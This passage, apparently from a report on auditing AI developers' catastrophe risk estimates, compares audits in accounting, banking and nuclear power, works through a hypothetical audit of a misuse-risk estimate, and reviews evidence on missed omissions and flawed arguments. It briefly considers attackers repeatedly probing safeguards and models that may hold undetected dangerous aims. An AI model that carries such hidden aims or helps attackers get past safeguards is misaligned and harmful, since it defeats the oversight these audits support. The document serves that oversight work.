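Evidence from real intelligence reports is less clear. *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports* (Stastny and Lehner, 2018) compared such reports with a prediction market where intelligence staff traded on the same questions. The market's probabilities were on average 11 percentage points closer to the truth, and reading the reports did not make readers more accurate on average. But the reports did not give numbers, so five analysts inferred the probabilities from the text. *Too soon to tell* (Mandel, 2019) argued that the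 study did not establish that the market was more accurate.

### Several risk analyses of the same plant

Industrial risk analysts, like AI developers, estimate how often rare disasters will happen. A single plant seldom has enough accidents to show whose estimate was right, but researchers can have several teams analyze the same plant and compare their estimates. If competent teams' estimates differ greatly, some of them must be badly wrong.

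The European Commission's Joint Research Centre organized an exercise of this kind around 1990, in which 11 teams analysed an ammonia storage plant. In the ASSURANCE project, which finished in 2002, seven experienced teams from different European countries used recognized methods to analyse another ammonia plant. For some accidents, their estimates of frequency differed by a factor of 100 or more. The teams also disagreed considerably about how far a dangerous gas cloud would spread.

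The teams had made different but defensible choices. They took failure rates for pipes and tanks from different databases, assumed different leak sizes and durations, and used different models of how ammonia spreads through the air. Multiplying the inputs together compounds such differences. If two teams differ by a factor of three on each of four inputs, always in the same direction, their final estimates differ by a factor of 3⁴, or 81.

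If one team estimates a risk at 1 in 10,000 a year and another estimates the same risk at 1 in 1,000,000, at least one of them is wrong by a factor of ten or more. Yet an auditor who graded both analyses on their documentation, methods and reasoning might give them the same high score. Even if the teams had agreed, both could have been wrong because they relied on the same faulty database.

In ASSURANCE, the teams that estimated probabilities largely agreed on which accidents mattered most, though they disagreed about how often those accidents would happen. Teams that ranked accidents by how bad the consequences could be reached quite different conclusions about which mattered most. So an audit of an AI developer may give better grounds for trusting the developer's ranking of dangers than for trusting its probability estimates, provided the auditor accepts the method behind the ranking.

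The organizers found the main sources of disagreement by breaking the analyses into small parts and comparing the teams' work on each. AI auditors could do the same if developers published their intermediate estimates. The disagreements would probably be larger, though, because AI developers have nothing comparable to the decades of data that chemical engineers have on leaking pipes.

### How someone could validate a process score

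To validate a process score for catastrophic AI risk directly, researchers would need graders to score many risk analyses of varying quality before anyone knew the outcomes. The researchers would then compare the scores with the accuracy of the estimates. The developers who write the analyses would have to know they would be graded, because people write differently for a grader. To find out whether good practice causes accuracy, the researchers would also have to assign some developers at random to follow the graded practices.

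Even where outcomes are common, researchers need about 85 independent analyses to detect a correlation of 0.3 between the quality of analysis and the accuracy of estimates as reliably as Mant and Hicks required. Only a few companies publish estimates of catastrophic AI risk, and one company's reports from successive years are hardly independent.

The lack of catastrophes is a worse obstacle than the small number of companies. After a year without a catastrophe, the lowest estimate gets the best Brier score, so researchers who compared process scores with accuracy would only be testing whether analyses with high process scores gave low estimates. They might then recommend the practices that lead analysts to underestimate the risk.

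Indirect validation is more practical. Several teams could estimate how often a safeguard would fail against determined attackers, and auditors could grade their analyses before other experts attacked the safeguard. After enough trials, the auditors would know whether their grades predicted accuracy and which criteria were useless. Researchers could also grade the safety reports of thousands of chemical plants and count the accidents over the following decade, which would at least test process grades on rare events.

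Neither study would show that better analysis produces more accurate estimates of the risk of an AI catastrophe. Experts can attack a safeguard hundreds of times, and chemical accidents happen somewhere every year, so estimates of those risks can be checked against outcomes. An estimate of the chance that a model has dangerous aims nobody has detected depends on assumptions that no study of this kind would test. If a process score predicted accuracy well for safeguards, it would be good evidence about the parts of a risk analysis that concern safeguards, but much weaker evidence about the rest.

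## What an audit of a risk analysis checks

The substitution claim also holds only if auditors can tell good analysis from bad. Accountants, banks and nuclear engineers already check estimates whose outcomes become known late or never, and their written rules are a useful guide to what an AI auditor could examine. But parts of these rules work only because somebody eventually learns how at least some estimates turned out.

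### Estimates in company accounts

Many figures in company accounts are estimates, such as how much a bank's borrowers will fail to repay or what a manufacturer's warranties will cost. The main international rules for auditing these estimates are in *ISA 540 (Revised), Auditing Accounting Estimates and Related Disclosures*, from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB). The standard applies to accounting periods beginning on or after 15 December 2019. The Philippine standard-setter, the AASC, reproduces the full text of ISA 540 in *Philippine Standard on Auditing 540 (Revised)*.

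Auditors can check an estimate by looking at later events, by testing how the company made it, or by making their own estimate. They can combine these approaches, for instance by testing one assumption against later events and another against the company's documents.

Later events often provide the clearest evidence of whether an estimate was right. If a company sells all its stock of a discontinued product shortly after the year ends, the auditor can compare the proceeds with the value in the accounts. But the outcome of a lawsuit may not be known until years after the auditor has to report. For some estimates, even a known outcome doesn't show whether the estimate was right. If a company estimates the market value of a building in December and sells it for less in March, the estimate may still have been right, because buyers may have changed their minds in between.

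When later events can't show whether a risk estimate was right, auditors can examine how the company produced it. They check whether the method suits its purpose, whether the calculations are correct, and whether the data are relevant and reliable. They also check whether the assumptions are consistent with one another and with those the company makes elsewhere. This last check would be easy to apply to an AI developer. If the developer assumes in its risk report that few customers will use a dangerous feature, but forecasts millions of users for that feature in its sales projections, at least one of the documents is wrong.

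Auditors pay most attention to assumptions where a reasonable change would materially alter the result. They also have to consider the company's choices together, because choices that are each defensible can form a pattern that suggests bias. AASC's text gives the example of a company that picks the most favourable end of a reasonable range for each of several assumptions.

An auditor who makes a separate estimate may reuse the company's method and data or replace them. If the auditor gives a range, every amount in it has to be reasonable and supported by enough evidence, so the auditor cannot avoid a dispute by widening the range to include the company's figure.

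Finally, auditors compare earlier estimates with what happened, to learn about the company's methods. Under the rules, they should not condemn a past judgment that was appropriate given the information available at the time. But if a company has underestimated its bad debts for five years in a row, they will probably question its next estimate more closely. This sensibly combines process and outcome accountability, but an auditor of catastrophe estimates cannot do the same.

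The auditor then decides whether the estimate is reasonable under the accounting rules, which is a weaker conclusion than that it is accurate. A reasonable estimate can still turn out to be badly wrong. It is also hard to tell how much the standard has helped. The questionnaire for IAASB's *Post-Implementation Review of ISA 540 (Revised)* (2026) covers perceived benefits and possible difficulties, but the answers cannot show whether companies' estimates have become more accurate.

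### Models in banks

Banks use statistical models to decide whom to lend to and to estimate how large their losses might be. In 2011 American regulators issued SR 11-7, guidance on how to check these models. Three agencies replaced it in April 2026 with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). According to a summary by the law firm Orrick, *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), the new version keeps the three components of validation but describes them more briefly.

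Reviewers assess a model's conceptual soundness by examining its design, assumptions and choice of data, and may compare it with other models. They also compare the model's output with what happened, which is called outcomes analysis. Suppose a bank's model predicts that 2% of 10,000 borrowers will default. If 300 default instead of the expected 200, the bank has good reason to think that the model is faulty or that the economy has changed. Finally, through ongoing monitoring, the bank checks whether the model still suits its current products, customers and markets.

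A developer cannot do outcomes analysis on a catastrophe estimate, but it can still do some monitoring. For example, it can notice that customers have started giving its AI system access to their bank accounts, which the original risk analysis did not consider.

Reviewers can assess conceptual soundness without outcomes. However, the Federal Reserve notes that when a model relies substantially on expert judgment, outcomes analysis helps to evaluate that judgment. Estimates of catastrophic AI risk rely heavily on expert judgment, so outcomes analysis would be especially useful for them, but they lack it.

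The guidance also calls for "effective challenge", which is critical analysis by people with relevant expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and enough influence in the organization to get things changed. An outside auditor may have the expertise and independence but lack the influence to make an AI developer revise its analysis.

Banks generally validate a model before first using it. If they need it urgently, they can use it before validation is finished but should consider limiting its use or watching its performance more closely. An AI developer in a hurry to release a system could accept similar limits until the audit is finished.

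A developer's risk estimate might not count as a model under this guidance, which excludes simple arithmetic of the kind found in spreadsheets. Multiplying three numbers is simple arithmetic, even if the numbers are as uncertain as a complicated model's output. The guidance also excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are new and changing quickly. It is not binding, and supervisors will not criticize a bank just for departing from it, although they can still act against unsafe practices.

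### Accidents at nuclear plants

Nuclear engineers have a problem more like AI developers' because they estimate how often very rare accidents happen. In a probabilistic risk assessment, analysts list the events that could start an accident, such as a burst pipe. They trace the combinations of equipment failures and human errors that would let each event damage the reactor core. If a pipe bursts once in 1,000 years of operation, and emergency cooling then fails one time in 1,000, this sequence damages the core about once in a million years. The analysts add up the frequencies of all the sequences.

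*Acceptability of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Results for Risk-Informed Activities* (2020) explains how the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) decides whether to rely on a probabilistic risk assessment. With some exceptions, the NRC endorses a joint standard from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers and the American Nuclear Society. Peer reviewers, who must understand both the plant and the methods and have no conflicts of interest, compare the assessment with this standard. NRC staff can then concentrate on the key assumptions and the weaknesses the reviewers found, instead of reviewing the whole assessment in depth.

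The reviewers check whether the analysts used accepted methods properly and, if they used other methods, whether those were adequate. They also identify assumptions that could greatly affect the results and judge whether they are reasonable.

The analysts have to account for dependencies between parts of the plant, such as two pumps that share a power supply. They also walk through the plant to confirm that it matches their information. An auditor of an AI developer could similarly check that the safeguards described in the risk report are the ones in use.

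The documentation must let someone else easily reproduce and justify the results. It includes the sources, methods, intermediate results, and assumptions with the reasons for them. Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*, similarly recommend that AI developers who are considering ways to reduce a risk record the process, the options and the reasons for their choices. They can leave security weaknesses out of public documents and show them to auditors instead.

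Core damage is rare, but equipment sometimes fails, so analysts can estimate equipment failure rates from the plant's own records and from experience elsewhere. An AI developer can collect comparable data on how often its safeguards fail in tests.

The comparison is weaker for misuse, because the NRC's guide excludes sabotage and other malicious acts from the human failures it covers. Unlike a pump failure, misuse of an AI system is deliberate, and the person attempting it looks for the weakest point in the system's safeguards.

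| Field | What depends on outcomes | What remains without them |
|---|---|---|
| Accounting | Evidence from later events, reviews of past estimates | Tests of method, assumptions and data, the auditor's own estimate |
| Banking | Outcomes analysis, part of monitoring | Conceptual soundness, checks for changed conditions |
| Nuclear power | Failure rates of equipment, frequencies of events that start accidents | Review of accident sequences, dependencies, assumptions and documentation |

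Auditors depend on outcomes more than the right-hand column suggests. An accountant considers a method for estimating bad debts reasonable partly because it has worked at other companies. AI auditors have much less experience of this kind to draw on. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) notes that most standards for managing AI risk predate today's general-purpose systems, and that scientists have not reached a stable consensus since.

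### A worked audit

Suppose a developer wants to estimate the risk that someone will misuse its AI system to cause a catastrophe. It expects ten serious attempts a year. It puts the chance that its safeguards fail in any one attempt at 2%, and the chance that such a failure leads to catastrophe at 5%. The estimate is

10 × 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.01 catastrophes a year,

or one in a hundred years.

An auditor can check the three inputs in different ways. The developer can count attempts over the next year, which will provide some evidence about the estimate of ten, although it may fail to detect some attempts. The auditor can test the 2% by running new trials. For the 5%, there are no relevant events to count and nobody can run a realistic trial, so the auditor has to rely on the developer's reasoning or make a separate estimate.

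The 2% comes from one safeguard failure in 50 trials. With so few trials, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate runs from about 0.05% to 10.6%. If the true rate were at the bottom of this interval, there would be only a 2.5% chance of seeing any failures in 50 trials, and if it were at the top, the chance of seeing one or none would also be 2.5%. Replacing the 2% with these two rates gives an annual risk of between 0.00025 and 0.053, so this input alone makes the result uncertain by a factor of about 200.

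More trials would narrow the interval for the failure rate, although a narrow interval can still miss the true rate. If the developer ran 1,000 trials and saw 20 failures, the interval would shrink to about 1.2% to 3.1%, and the annual risk would be between about 0.006 and 0.015.

The auditor next asks whether the factors are independent. The documents show that the developer expects nine attempts a year from amateurs and one from a skilled group:

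| | Attempts a year | Chance that safeguards fail | Chance that a failure leads to catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amateurs | 9 | 1% | 1% |
| Skilled group | 1 | 11% | 41% |
| Average over attempts | | 2% | 5% |

The developer has calculated both averages correctly, but it should not have multiplied them. The people most likely to get past the safeguards are also the most likely to cause a catastrophe if they do. Calculating the risk separately for each group gives

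9 × 0.01 × 0.01 + 1 × 0.11 × 0.41 = 0.046,

which is more than four times the developer's figure. The developer averaged the 5% over all attempts, when it needed the average over attempts that get past the safeguards. That average is 23%.

The auditor also asks whether the trials resemble real attempts. Each trial was a single session with the AI system, but a serious attacker might come back 20 times. If the sessions are independent and the safeguards fail in 2% of them, the chance of at least one failure in 20 sessions is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. Putting this into the developer's original formula gives an annual risk of 0.17. The true figure could be higher, because attackers learn from their failures, or lower, because the developer may ban them after a few tries. The auditor needs to know how real attackers behave, which the trial results do not show.

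Finally, the auditor tries to reproduce the figures from the documents, and finds records of 60 trials instead of 50. The developer left out ten, three of which ended in failure, without saying why. Counting all 60 gives a failure rate of 4/60, or 6.7%, and an annual risk of 0.033. There may be a good reason for leaving them out, such as a fault in the test equipment, but the developer should give it in the documents.

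An outsider could also reproduce the average of 5%. However, the 41% used to calculate it is based only on the opinion of senior staff, and repeating the calculation does not confirm that opinion. The auditor could ask other experts and decide that anything from 10% to 60% is reasonable for the skilled group. The annual risk would then be between 0.012 and 0.067.

The auditor can grade these findings using accounting's distinction between an estimate that is wrong and one that lacks enough evidence. The audit criteria might require the developer to give a source and an interval for each measured input, state the basis of each judgment, and account for every trial.

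| Finding | Did the developer follow the procedure? | Grade for the reasoning | Annual risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No interval for the 2% | No | Unsupported | 0.00025 to 0.053 |
| Average taken over all attempts | Yes | Wrong | 0.046 |
| One session in each trial | Yes | Wrong if attackers return | 0.17 with 20 independent sessions |
| Ten trials left out | No | Unsupported | 0.033 if they count |
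| Only staff opinion behind the 41% | Yes | Unsupported | 0.012 to 0.067 |

The last row also corrects the average, while each of the others changes only one thing in the original calculation.

The seriousness of a finding depends on the decision the estimate supports. Suppose the developer has promised not to release a system with an estimated risk above 0.02 a year. Any of these findings could raise the estimate above that limit, so the developer should resolve them before release. By contrast, a report that describes 0.01 expected catastrophes a year as a 1% annual probability is only slightly wrong, because the probability is 0.995% if the events are independent. The auditor can note this error without pursuing it further.

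The auditor should also look for a pattern of favourable choices, which accountants treat as a sign of bias. If the evidence supported anything from 10 to 30 attempts, a failure rate from 2% to 6%, and a chance of catastrophe from 5% to 15%, the developer would have chosen the lowest reasonable figure every time. The middle of each range would give 20 × 0.04 × 0.10 = 0.08, eight times the developer's estimate, even though each of the developer's figures is reasonable on its own.

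None of these checks gives the auditor the true risk. The auditor can say that the documents do not support 0.01 and can give a range that seems reasonable. But that range covers only the kind of misuse the developer described, and the developer may have left out other routes to catastrophe.

### Following the procedure and reasoning well

In the worked example, the finding that could change the estimate most is about the length of the trials, where the developer had followed the procedure. An auditor with a checklist would find the missing interval and the missing trials because both are visible omissions. But the auditor has to know something about attackers to realize that one session is a poor test.

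Checking whether people followed a procedure is often called compliance checking, and a substantive review judges whether their reasoning is sound. Banks often give the two jobs to different people. Under the Federal Reserve's guidance, a bank's internal auditors check whether the people who validate its models work rigorously and whether the bank follows its policies. The auditors generally don't validate models themselves.

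The NRC makes a similar distinction within peer review. Analysts have usually either met a procedural requirement or not, but technical requirements call for more judgment. For example, if analysts properly define the boundaries of most components but forget a few, reviewers can treat the omissions as isolated mistakes, though the analysts should still fix them or show that they are irrelevant. Analysts who define no component boundaries at all have failed the requirement.

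An analysis that meets the usual technical standard may not be good enough for a particular decision. Nuclear analysts do not normally include pipe failures in their basic model, but a plant that wants to change how it inspects its pipes has to add them. Similarly, a risk analysis that is adequate for releasing a chatbot may not be enough for letting the same AI system run experiments inside the company.

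Auditors can test a company's controls, such as a rule that a senior manager must approve each estimate, or they can examine the estimate directly. According to AASC's text, effective controls may be harder to design for subjective judgments than for complicated calculations, and managers can more easily override the manual checks that such judgments need. Auditors may therefore rely more on examining the estimate directly when it is highly subjective, as estimates of catastrophic AI risk are.

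Compliance checks are still worth doing because they take little work and two auditors are likely to agree on whether a report contains an interval. Auditors are less likely to agree on whether an assumption is reasonable, as the graders of intelligence reports found. But the auditor should report compliance separately from judgments about whether the analysis is reasonable. Otherwise, a developer that meets 19 of 20 requirements but bases its estimate on unrealistic trials could score 95%, and readers might take that score as a measure of how much to trust the estimate.

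### Proposals for auditing AI developers

Several proposals from 2026 would have outsiders examine how AI companies work as well as what their systems do. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) offer tools for this in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*. A responsibility matrix shows who should do what at each stage of a project. Assessors interview these people, compare the work with a table of good practices, and write a report that recommends improvements. Kim and colleagues call this assurance because they associate auditing with finding fault after the event.

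Kim and colleagues tried the tools on software that labels business documents at a large company and on a system that a public agency uses to allocate housing assistance. They also interviewed six experts. The results suggest that assessors can use the tools in quite different organizations and find real problems. However, neither system resembles one that might cause a catastrophe, and the study does not try to show that good processes lead to good outcomes. It treats this as a widely accepted premise, which the substitution claim also needs.

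*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes that auditors test whether an AI company's staff understand the work they approve. AI now writes at least three-quarters of the new code at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Anthropic reported that Claude led 26% of its research and development in August 2026, meaning that Claude completed most of a task while a person supervised and approved the result. People can approve work without understanding it, and their approval then provides little protection.

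In a comprehension audit, independent auditors choose a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to how the company trains its models. They study it before telling the people responsible, then call a meeting on short notice so that those people can't catch up on what they should already know. In the meeting, which resembles a doctoral oral exam, staff explain what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail, without using AI to produce their answers. No one person has to know everything, but someone has to give an adequate answer on each important aspect.

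The auditors give a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. After a failure, the company must stop releasing anything that depends on the work, even internally, until it fixes the problem. Staff can appeal, and a poor result should not count against them in performance reviews, so they have less reason to bluff.

The auditors could examine only a sample of the work. If a share q of it would fail, and they choose n pieces at random, the chance of finding at least one failure is

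1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

Seventeen audits give a 99% chance of finding a failure if a quarter of the work would fail, but only a 58% chance if 5% would. In the second case, it takes 90 audits to reach 99%. Bodkin and colleagues therefore suggest that auditors also look for warning signs, such as large changes that hardly anyone has reviewed.

A risk analysis is important enough that auditors could question its authors every time, rather than at random. In the worked example, they might ask why a trial with one session is a fair test. A staff member who understood the analysis might explain that the company bans attackers after two failed attempts, which would be useful evidence missing from the report. Someone who had only approved a text written by AI would probably have no answer.

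Bodkin and colleagues have data on the problem but less on whether their solution works. They found that people in leading open-source AI projects were producing more code and writing fewer review comments per line. This is consistent with a loss of understanding, but it does not show that comprehension audits would restore that understanding.

Other schemes differ in how much they let auditors see. Bodkin and colleagues describe a scheme by Brundage and others that has four levels of assurance. From the second level up, auditors would spend months with a developer, have deep access to its systems and interview its staff. AEF-1, a voluntary standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, covers evaluators' independence and their access to the AI system, but does not require access to the people who built it. Anthropic and OpenAI hold certificates under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing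 AI. The audit for this certificate is mainly a compliance check that the company has certain management processes.

An auditor with only the access AEF-1 requires could test the safeguards in the worked example but might never learn about the ten missing trials. Interviews would make them easier to find. But staff can clearly explain an analysis that is wrong, and there are questions nobody at the company can answer. Bodkin and colleagues do not expect staff to explain the root causes of an AI model's behaviour any better than the rest of the industry can. A team could therefore pass a comprehension audit without knowing whether its model has dangerous aims.

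## Errors that a careful audit can miss

An auditor can check every figure in a risk report and still overlook a danger that the report leaves out. Whether auditors can tell good analysis from bad therefore depends partly on whether people notice omissions. Psychologists have tested this with a diagram of reasons a car might not start.

### Missing branches

A fault tree is an engineering diagram that begins with a failure and branches into its possible causes. In *Facts vs. Fears*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) describe an experiment they first published in 1978. They gave college students a fault tree for a car that won't start, with branches for six main causes (the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, other engine problems and mischief) and a seventh for "all other problems". The students estimated how many of every 100 failures to start belonged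 to each branch.

Other students saw a diagram with three of the six main causes removed. Everyone's instructions included a warning that the listed causes probably did not cover all possibilities. Students who noticed the gaps should have added the missing causes' share to "all other problems".

| Participants | Causes removed | "Other" with full diagram | "Other" with shortened diagram | What it should have been |
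|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Students | Battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 21.5% | 44.1% |

The last column is the total that people with the full diagram gave to "other" and to the three causes left out of the shortened diagram. In the first row, students should have moved 39 percentage points into "other" but moved about six.

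The mechanics, who had about 15 years of experience on average, moved 15.5 points out of 38. Slovic and colleagues describe them as almost as insensitive to omissions as laypeople. That seems a little harsh, but the mechanics did miss more than half of what had been omitted. Only 29 mechanics took part.

In a second experiment, people who saw a shortened diagram also gave lower estimates of the overall chance that a car would fail to start. An auditor who reads a developer's incomplete list of dangers may similarly underestimate the total risk.

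The main reason seems to be that people give too little weight to causes that don't come to mind, as Russo and Kolzow (1994) found in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*. Asking people to think of more causes does not necessarily help. In *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* (2000), people who came up with more causes gave a smaller share to "other" than people who came up with fewer. Thinking of many causes was hard, and they apparently took the difficulty as a sign that few remained. People who knew the subject well relied more on the causes they had recalled and were less biased by a shortened diagram, although they still did not fully adjust for it.

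Auditors have some advantages over these participants, because they can spend weeks on a report and looking for gaps is part of their job. But nobody has seen an AI catastrophe, so auditors lack the kind of experience a mechanic gets from seeing hundreds of cars that would not start.

### Checking a company's figure piece by piece

Auditors also tend to follow the structure of the analysis they are given. Griffith, Hammersley and Kadous (2015), in *Audits of Complex Estimates as Verification of Management Numbers*, interviewed 24 very experienced auditors about how they check figures such as the market value of an asset that rarely trades. Although the accounting rules let them make their own estimate, the auditors overwhelmingly chose to test the details of the company's.

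The auditors described checking an estimate one element at a time. As we would expect from this approach, they reported sometimes failing to notice that the estimate conflicted with the company's other data or with conditions outside the company. In the worked audit in the previous section, an auditor who verified each of the developer's two averages separately would not have noticed that multiplying them was a mistake.

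Griffith and colleagues argue that auditors learned to verify items one by one on accounts with little uncertainty, such as cash, and that audit firms carried this habit over to estimates, where it works less well. Auditing standards and the firms' own policies emphasize testing the company's model, and inspections of auditors' work reinforce this.

Griffith and colleagues also blame the division of knowledge between auditors and the valuation specialists they employ. Auditors rely on the specialists to identify and challenge the critical assumptions. A later study, *Division of Labor Between Auditors and Valuation Specialists*, predicts little improvement from amended American standards, because they would neither require auditors to learn about valuation nor make specialists more responsible for the outcome. An audit of an AI developer would probably need specialists in biology, computer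 security and machine learning, and someone else to combine their opinions. A biologist might assume that the security expert had checked who could access the model, while the security expert assumed that access hardly mattered because the model was weak in biology.

This evidence comes from auditors' descriptions of their own work, so it does not show how many bad estimates passed an audit. It is still worrying, because auditors have little reason to exaggerate how much they rely on their clients.

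Even an auditor who challenges everything may be unable to give the assurance people want. Accountants call an error material if it is large enough to affect a reader's decisions. Christensen, Glover and Wood (2012), in *Extreme Estimation Uncertainty in Fair Value Estimates*, found that some estimates reported by public companies had a range of uncertainty many times greater than the threshold for a material error. Suppose an error of $5 million would be material, but an asset could reasonably be worth anything from $300 million to $350 million. No amount of checking will let the auditor say that the company's figure is right to within $5 million.

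Christensen and colleagues suggest that current standards may place an unrealistic burden on auditors in such cases. An auditor of an AI developer could have the same difficulty. In the worked audit, the reasonable range for one input alone meant that the risk could be above or below the developer's limit for release. The auditor could report that range but could not honestly say that the system was below the limit.

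### When the argument itself may be wrong

Suppose an auditor finds nothing wrong with a report that puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a million. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that this is only the probability of catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. The total risk is

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A),

where X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound. In words, it is the risk if the argument is sound times the chance that it is sound, plus the risk if the argument is flawed times the chance that it is flawed.

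If the chance of a flaw is 1% and the risk given a flaw is 1 in 1,000, the total is

0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.001 × 0.01 ≈ 0.000011,

or about 11 in a million. Ten of the 11 come from the possibility of a flaw.

Suppose an audit rejects 80% of flawed analyses and no sound ones. Out of 100,000 reports like this one, 1,000 would be flawed. The audit would reject 800 of these and pass the other 200, along with all 99,000 sound reports. A report that passes therefore has a 200/99,200 chance of being flawed, or about 0.2%, and the total risk is about three in a million. The table shows how the result changes with the quality of the audit.

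| Share of flawed analyses the audit rejects | Chance of a flaw after a pass | Total risk per million |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 11 |
| 80% | 0.2% | 3 |
| 90% | 0.1% | 2 |
| 99% | 0.01% | 1.1 |

The audit that catches 80% of flawed analyses is useful, because passing it lowers the estimated total risk by almost three-quarters. But the remaining chance that the analysis is flawed still adds two in a million to the estimate, twice the risk stated in the report. Auditors would have to catch about 90% of flawed analyses to reduce that addition to the stated risk.

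Nobody knows what share of flawed risk analyses AI auditors catch. Researchers could plant errors in sample analyses and count how many the auditors find. This test would be useful, but it would probably overstate how well the auditors do, because researchers can only plant errors they have thought of.

The chance of a flaw is also uncertain, but Ord and colleagues look for evidence in published research. They cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers would be retracted if every journal got as much scrutiny as the best ones. The share with serious flaws must be higher, since many flawed papers are never retracted. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding and copying.

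The hardest number to estimate is the risk if the argument behind the estimate is flawed. For a new dam, someone who distrusts the engineers can still use the failure rate of other dams, about 1 in 300 of which fail when the reservoir is first filled, according to Slovic and colleagues. AI developers have no comparable record of past failures from which to estimate this risk.

A possible flaw in a report matters more when the risk it claims is very small. Ord and colleagues accept that, in general, a flaw could just as easily mean that the true risk is lower than claimed, but a claim of one in a million leaves hardly any room for the risk to be lower and a great deal for it to be higher. If a developer puts the annual risk at 0.1%, and an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance of a flaw that would make it 2%, the total is 0.29%, nearly three times the claim. If the developer had claimed 2%,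 the same doubt would not have changed the estimate.

A safety analysis for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator in New York State, shows that a flaw does not always mean danger. Some people feared the collider might create a form of matter that would consume the Earth. Physicists put the risk below two in a billion per year of operation, partly because cosmic rays had caused similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the Moon or the stars.

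The collider had run for five years before Tegmark and Bostrom noticed a gap in this reasoning. Observers can exist only on a planet that has survived, so they can infer little from their own planet's survival about how often planets are destroyed. When Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this, the upper limit on the risk fell to one in a trillion a year, but nobody could have known beforehand that the correction would be reassuring. Ord and colleagues also note that the original argument had about 30 steps. Even if each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, far greater than the risk the argument was meant to rule out.

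Ord and colleagues divide flaws into errors of calculation, model and theory. Auditors are likely to find some of these much more easily than others. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one program used imperial units and another expected metric ones. An auditor who repeated the calculation could have caught the mismatch.

A model can be wrong even if every calculation is right. In 1954 American physicists tested a hydrogen bomb that they expected to yield four to eight megatons, and it yielded 15. They had overlooked how much energy one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute. To find the error, an auditor would have had to ask what else in the bomb might react.

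Lord Kelvin estimated from the planet's heat that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old. No auditor of his time could have corrected the estimate, because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay produces more heat. Estimates of AI risk may contain the same kind of error, since scientists do not fully understand how AI models acquire their aims.

### The Reactor Safety Study

The history of nuclear risk assessment shows what expert reviewers can and cannot find in an analysis. In the 1950s, statisticians and engineers at General Electric tried to calculate the probability of a reactor disaster. One difficulty was imagining all the ways a reactor could fail, according to *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* (Bartel, 2016). In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission, which then regulated American reactors, began a much larger attempt under Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at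 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. More than 50 people worked on it for three years. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which succeeded the Atomic Energy Commission as regulator, published the result as the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975).

The NRC announced that the risk was very low compared with other dangers. It put the annual chance that someone living near a plant would die in a reactor accident at one in five billion. Critics objected to the study's methods and to how its staff had handled comments on the draft. After Congressman Morris Udall expressed misgivings, the NRC appointed a review group in 1977 under the physicist Harold Lewis. Its seven members included past critics and defenders of the study, as well as people who had not been involved.

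*Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978) presented the results of a year-long review of the Reactor Safety Study. The reviewers praised the study's basic method, probabilistic risk assessment with fault trees and similar diagrams, and thought the study gave the most complete picture available of how reactor accidents could happen and which ones mattered most.

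The reviewers were much more critical of the numbers. They could not tell whether the study's accident probabilities were too high or too low, but believed that its error bounds, the ranges meant to contain the true values, were "greatly understated". The data were often inadequate, and some of the statistical methods were wrong. The study also dealt poorly with common cause failures, in which one event disables several safety systems at once. In 1975, for instance, a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama damaged all five emergency cooling systems because their cables ran too close together.

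The same fire also showed an error in the opposite direction. People at the plant adapted to the emergency as it developed, and the study gave no credit for this. Lewis and colleagues found so many errors in both directions that they could not tell whether the study's risk estimates were too high or too low overall.

Overconfidence may explain part of the trouble with the study's error bounds. Slovic and colleagues report that when people give a range they are 98% sure contains the true value, the true value lies outside it 20% to 50% of the time instead of 2%. The study's team set its bounds by the same procedure that produced this overconfidence in experiments.

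The nuclear industry disputed some of the criticism. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* argued that the study's average risk estimate was most likely too high by a factor of 12. But it also found the error bars too small by a factor of 13, which supports the reviewers' main complaint. The only concession in another industry report, which *WASH-1400* (1981) discusses, was that the bounds were perhaps understated. Lewis said on television, in The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, that he thought Rasmussen agreed about the uncertainty.

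Lewis and colleagues also complained that nobody could follow a calculation from start to finish, which made the work hard for outside experts to check. Those experts' review of the draft had been inadequate. Most politicians and members of the public read only the executive summary, which did not make the uncertainty clear. An AI auditor should check that a risk report's summary matches its analysis, because few readers will read more than the summary.

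In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary and said it no longer considered the estimate of overall risk reliable. Its chairman sent the new policy to Congress with instructions to the staff (Hendrie 1979). The staff could still use the method to compare the importance of different accidents, but could not base a regulatory decision mainly on the study's probabilities. They also had to send the critical review to everyone known to have received the original study.

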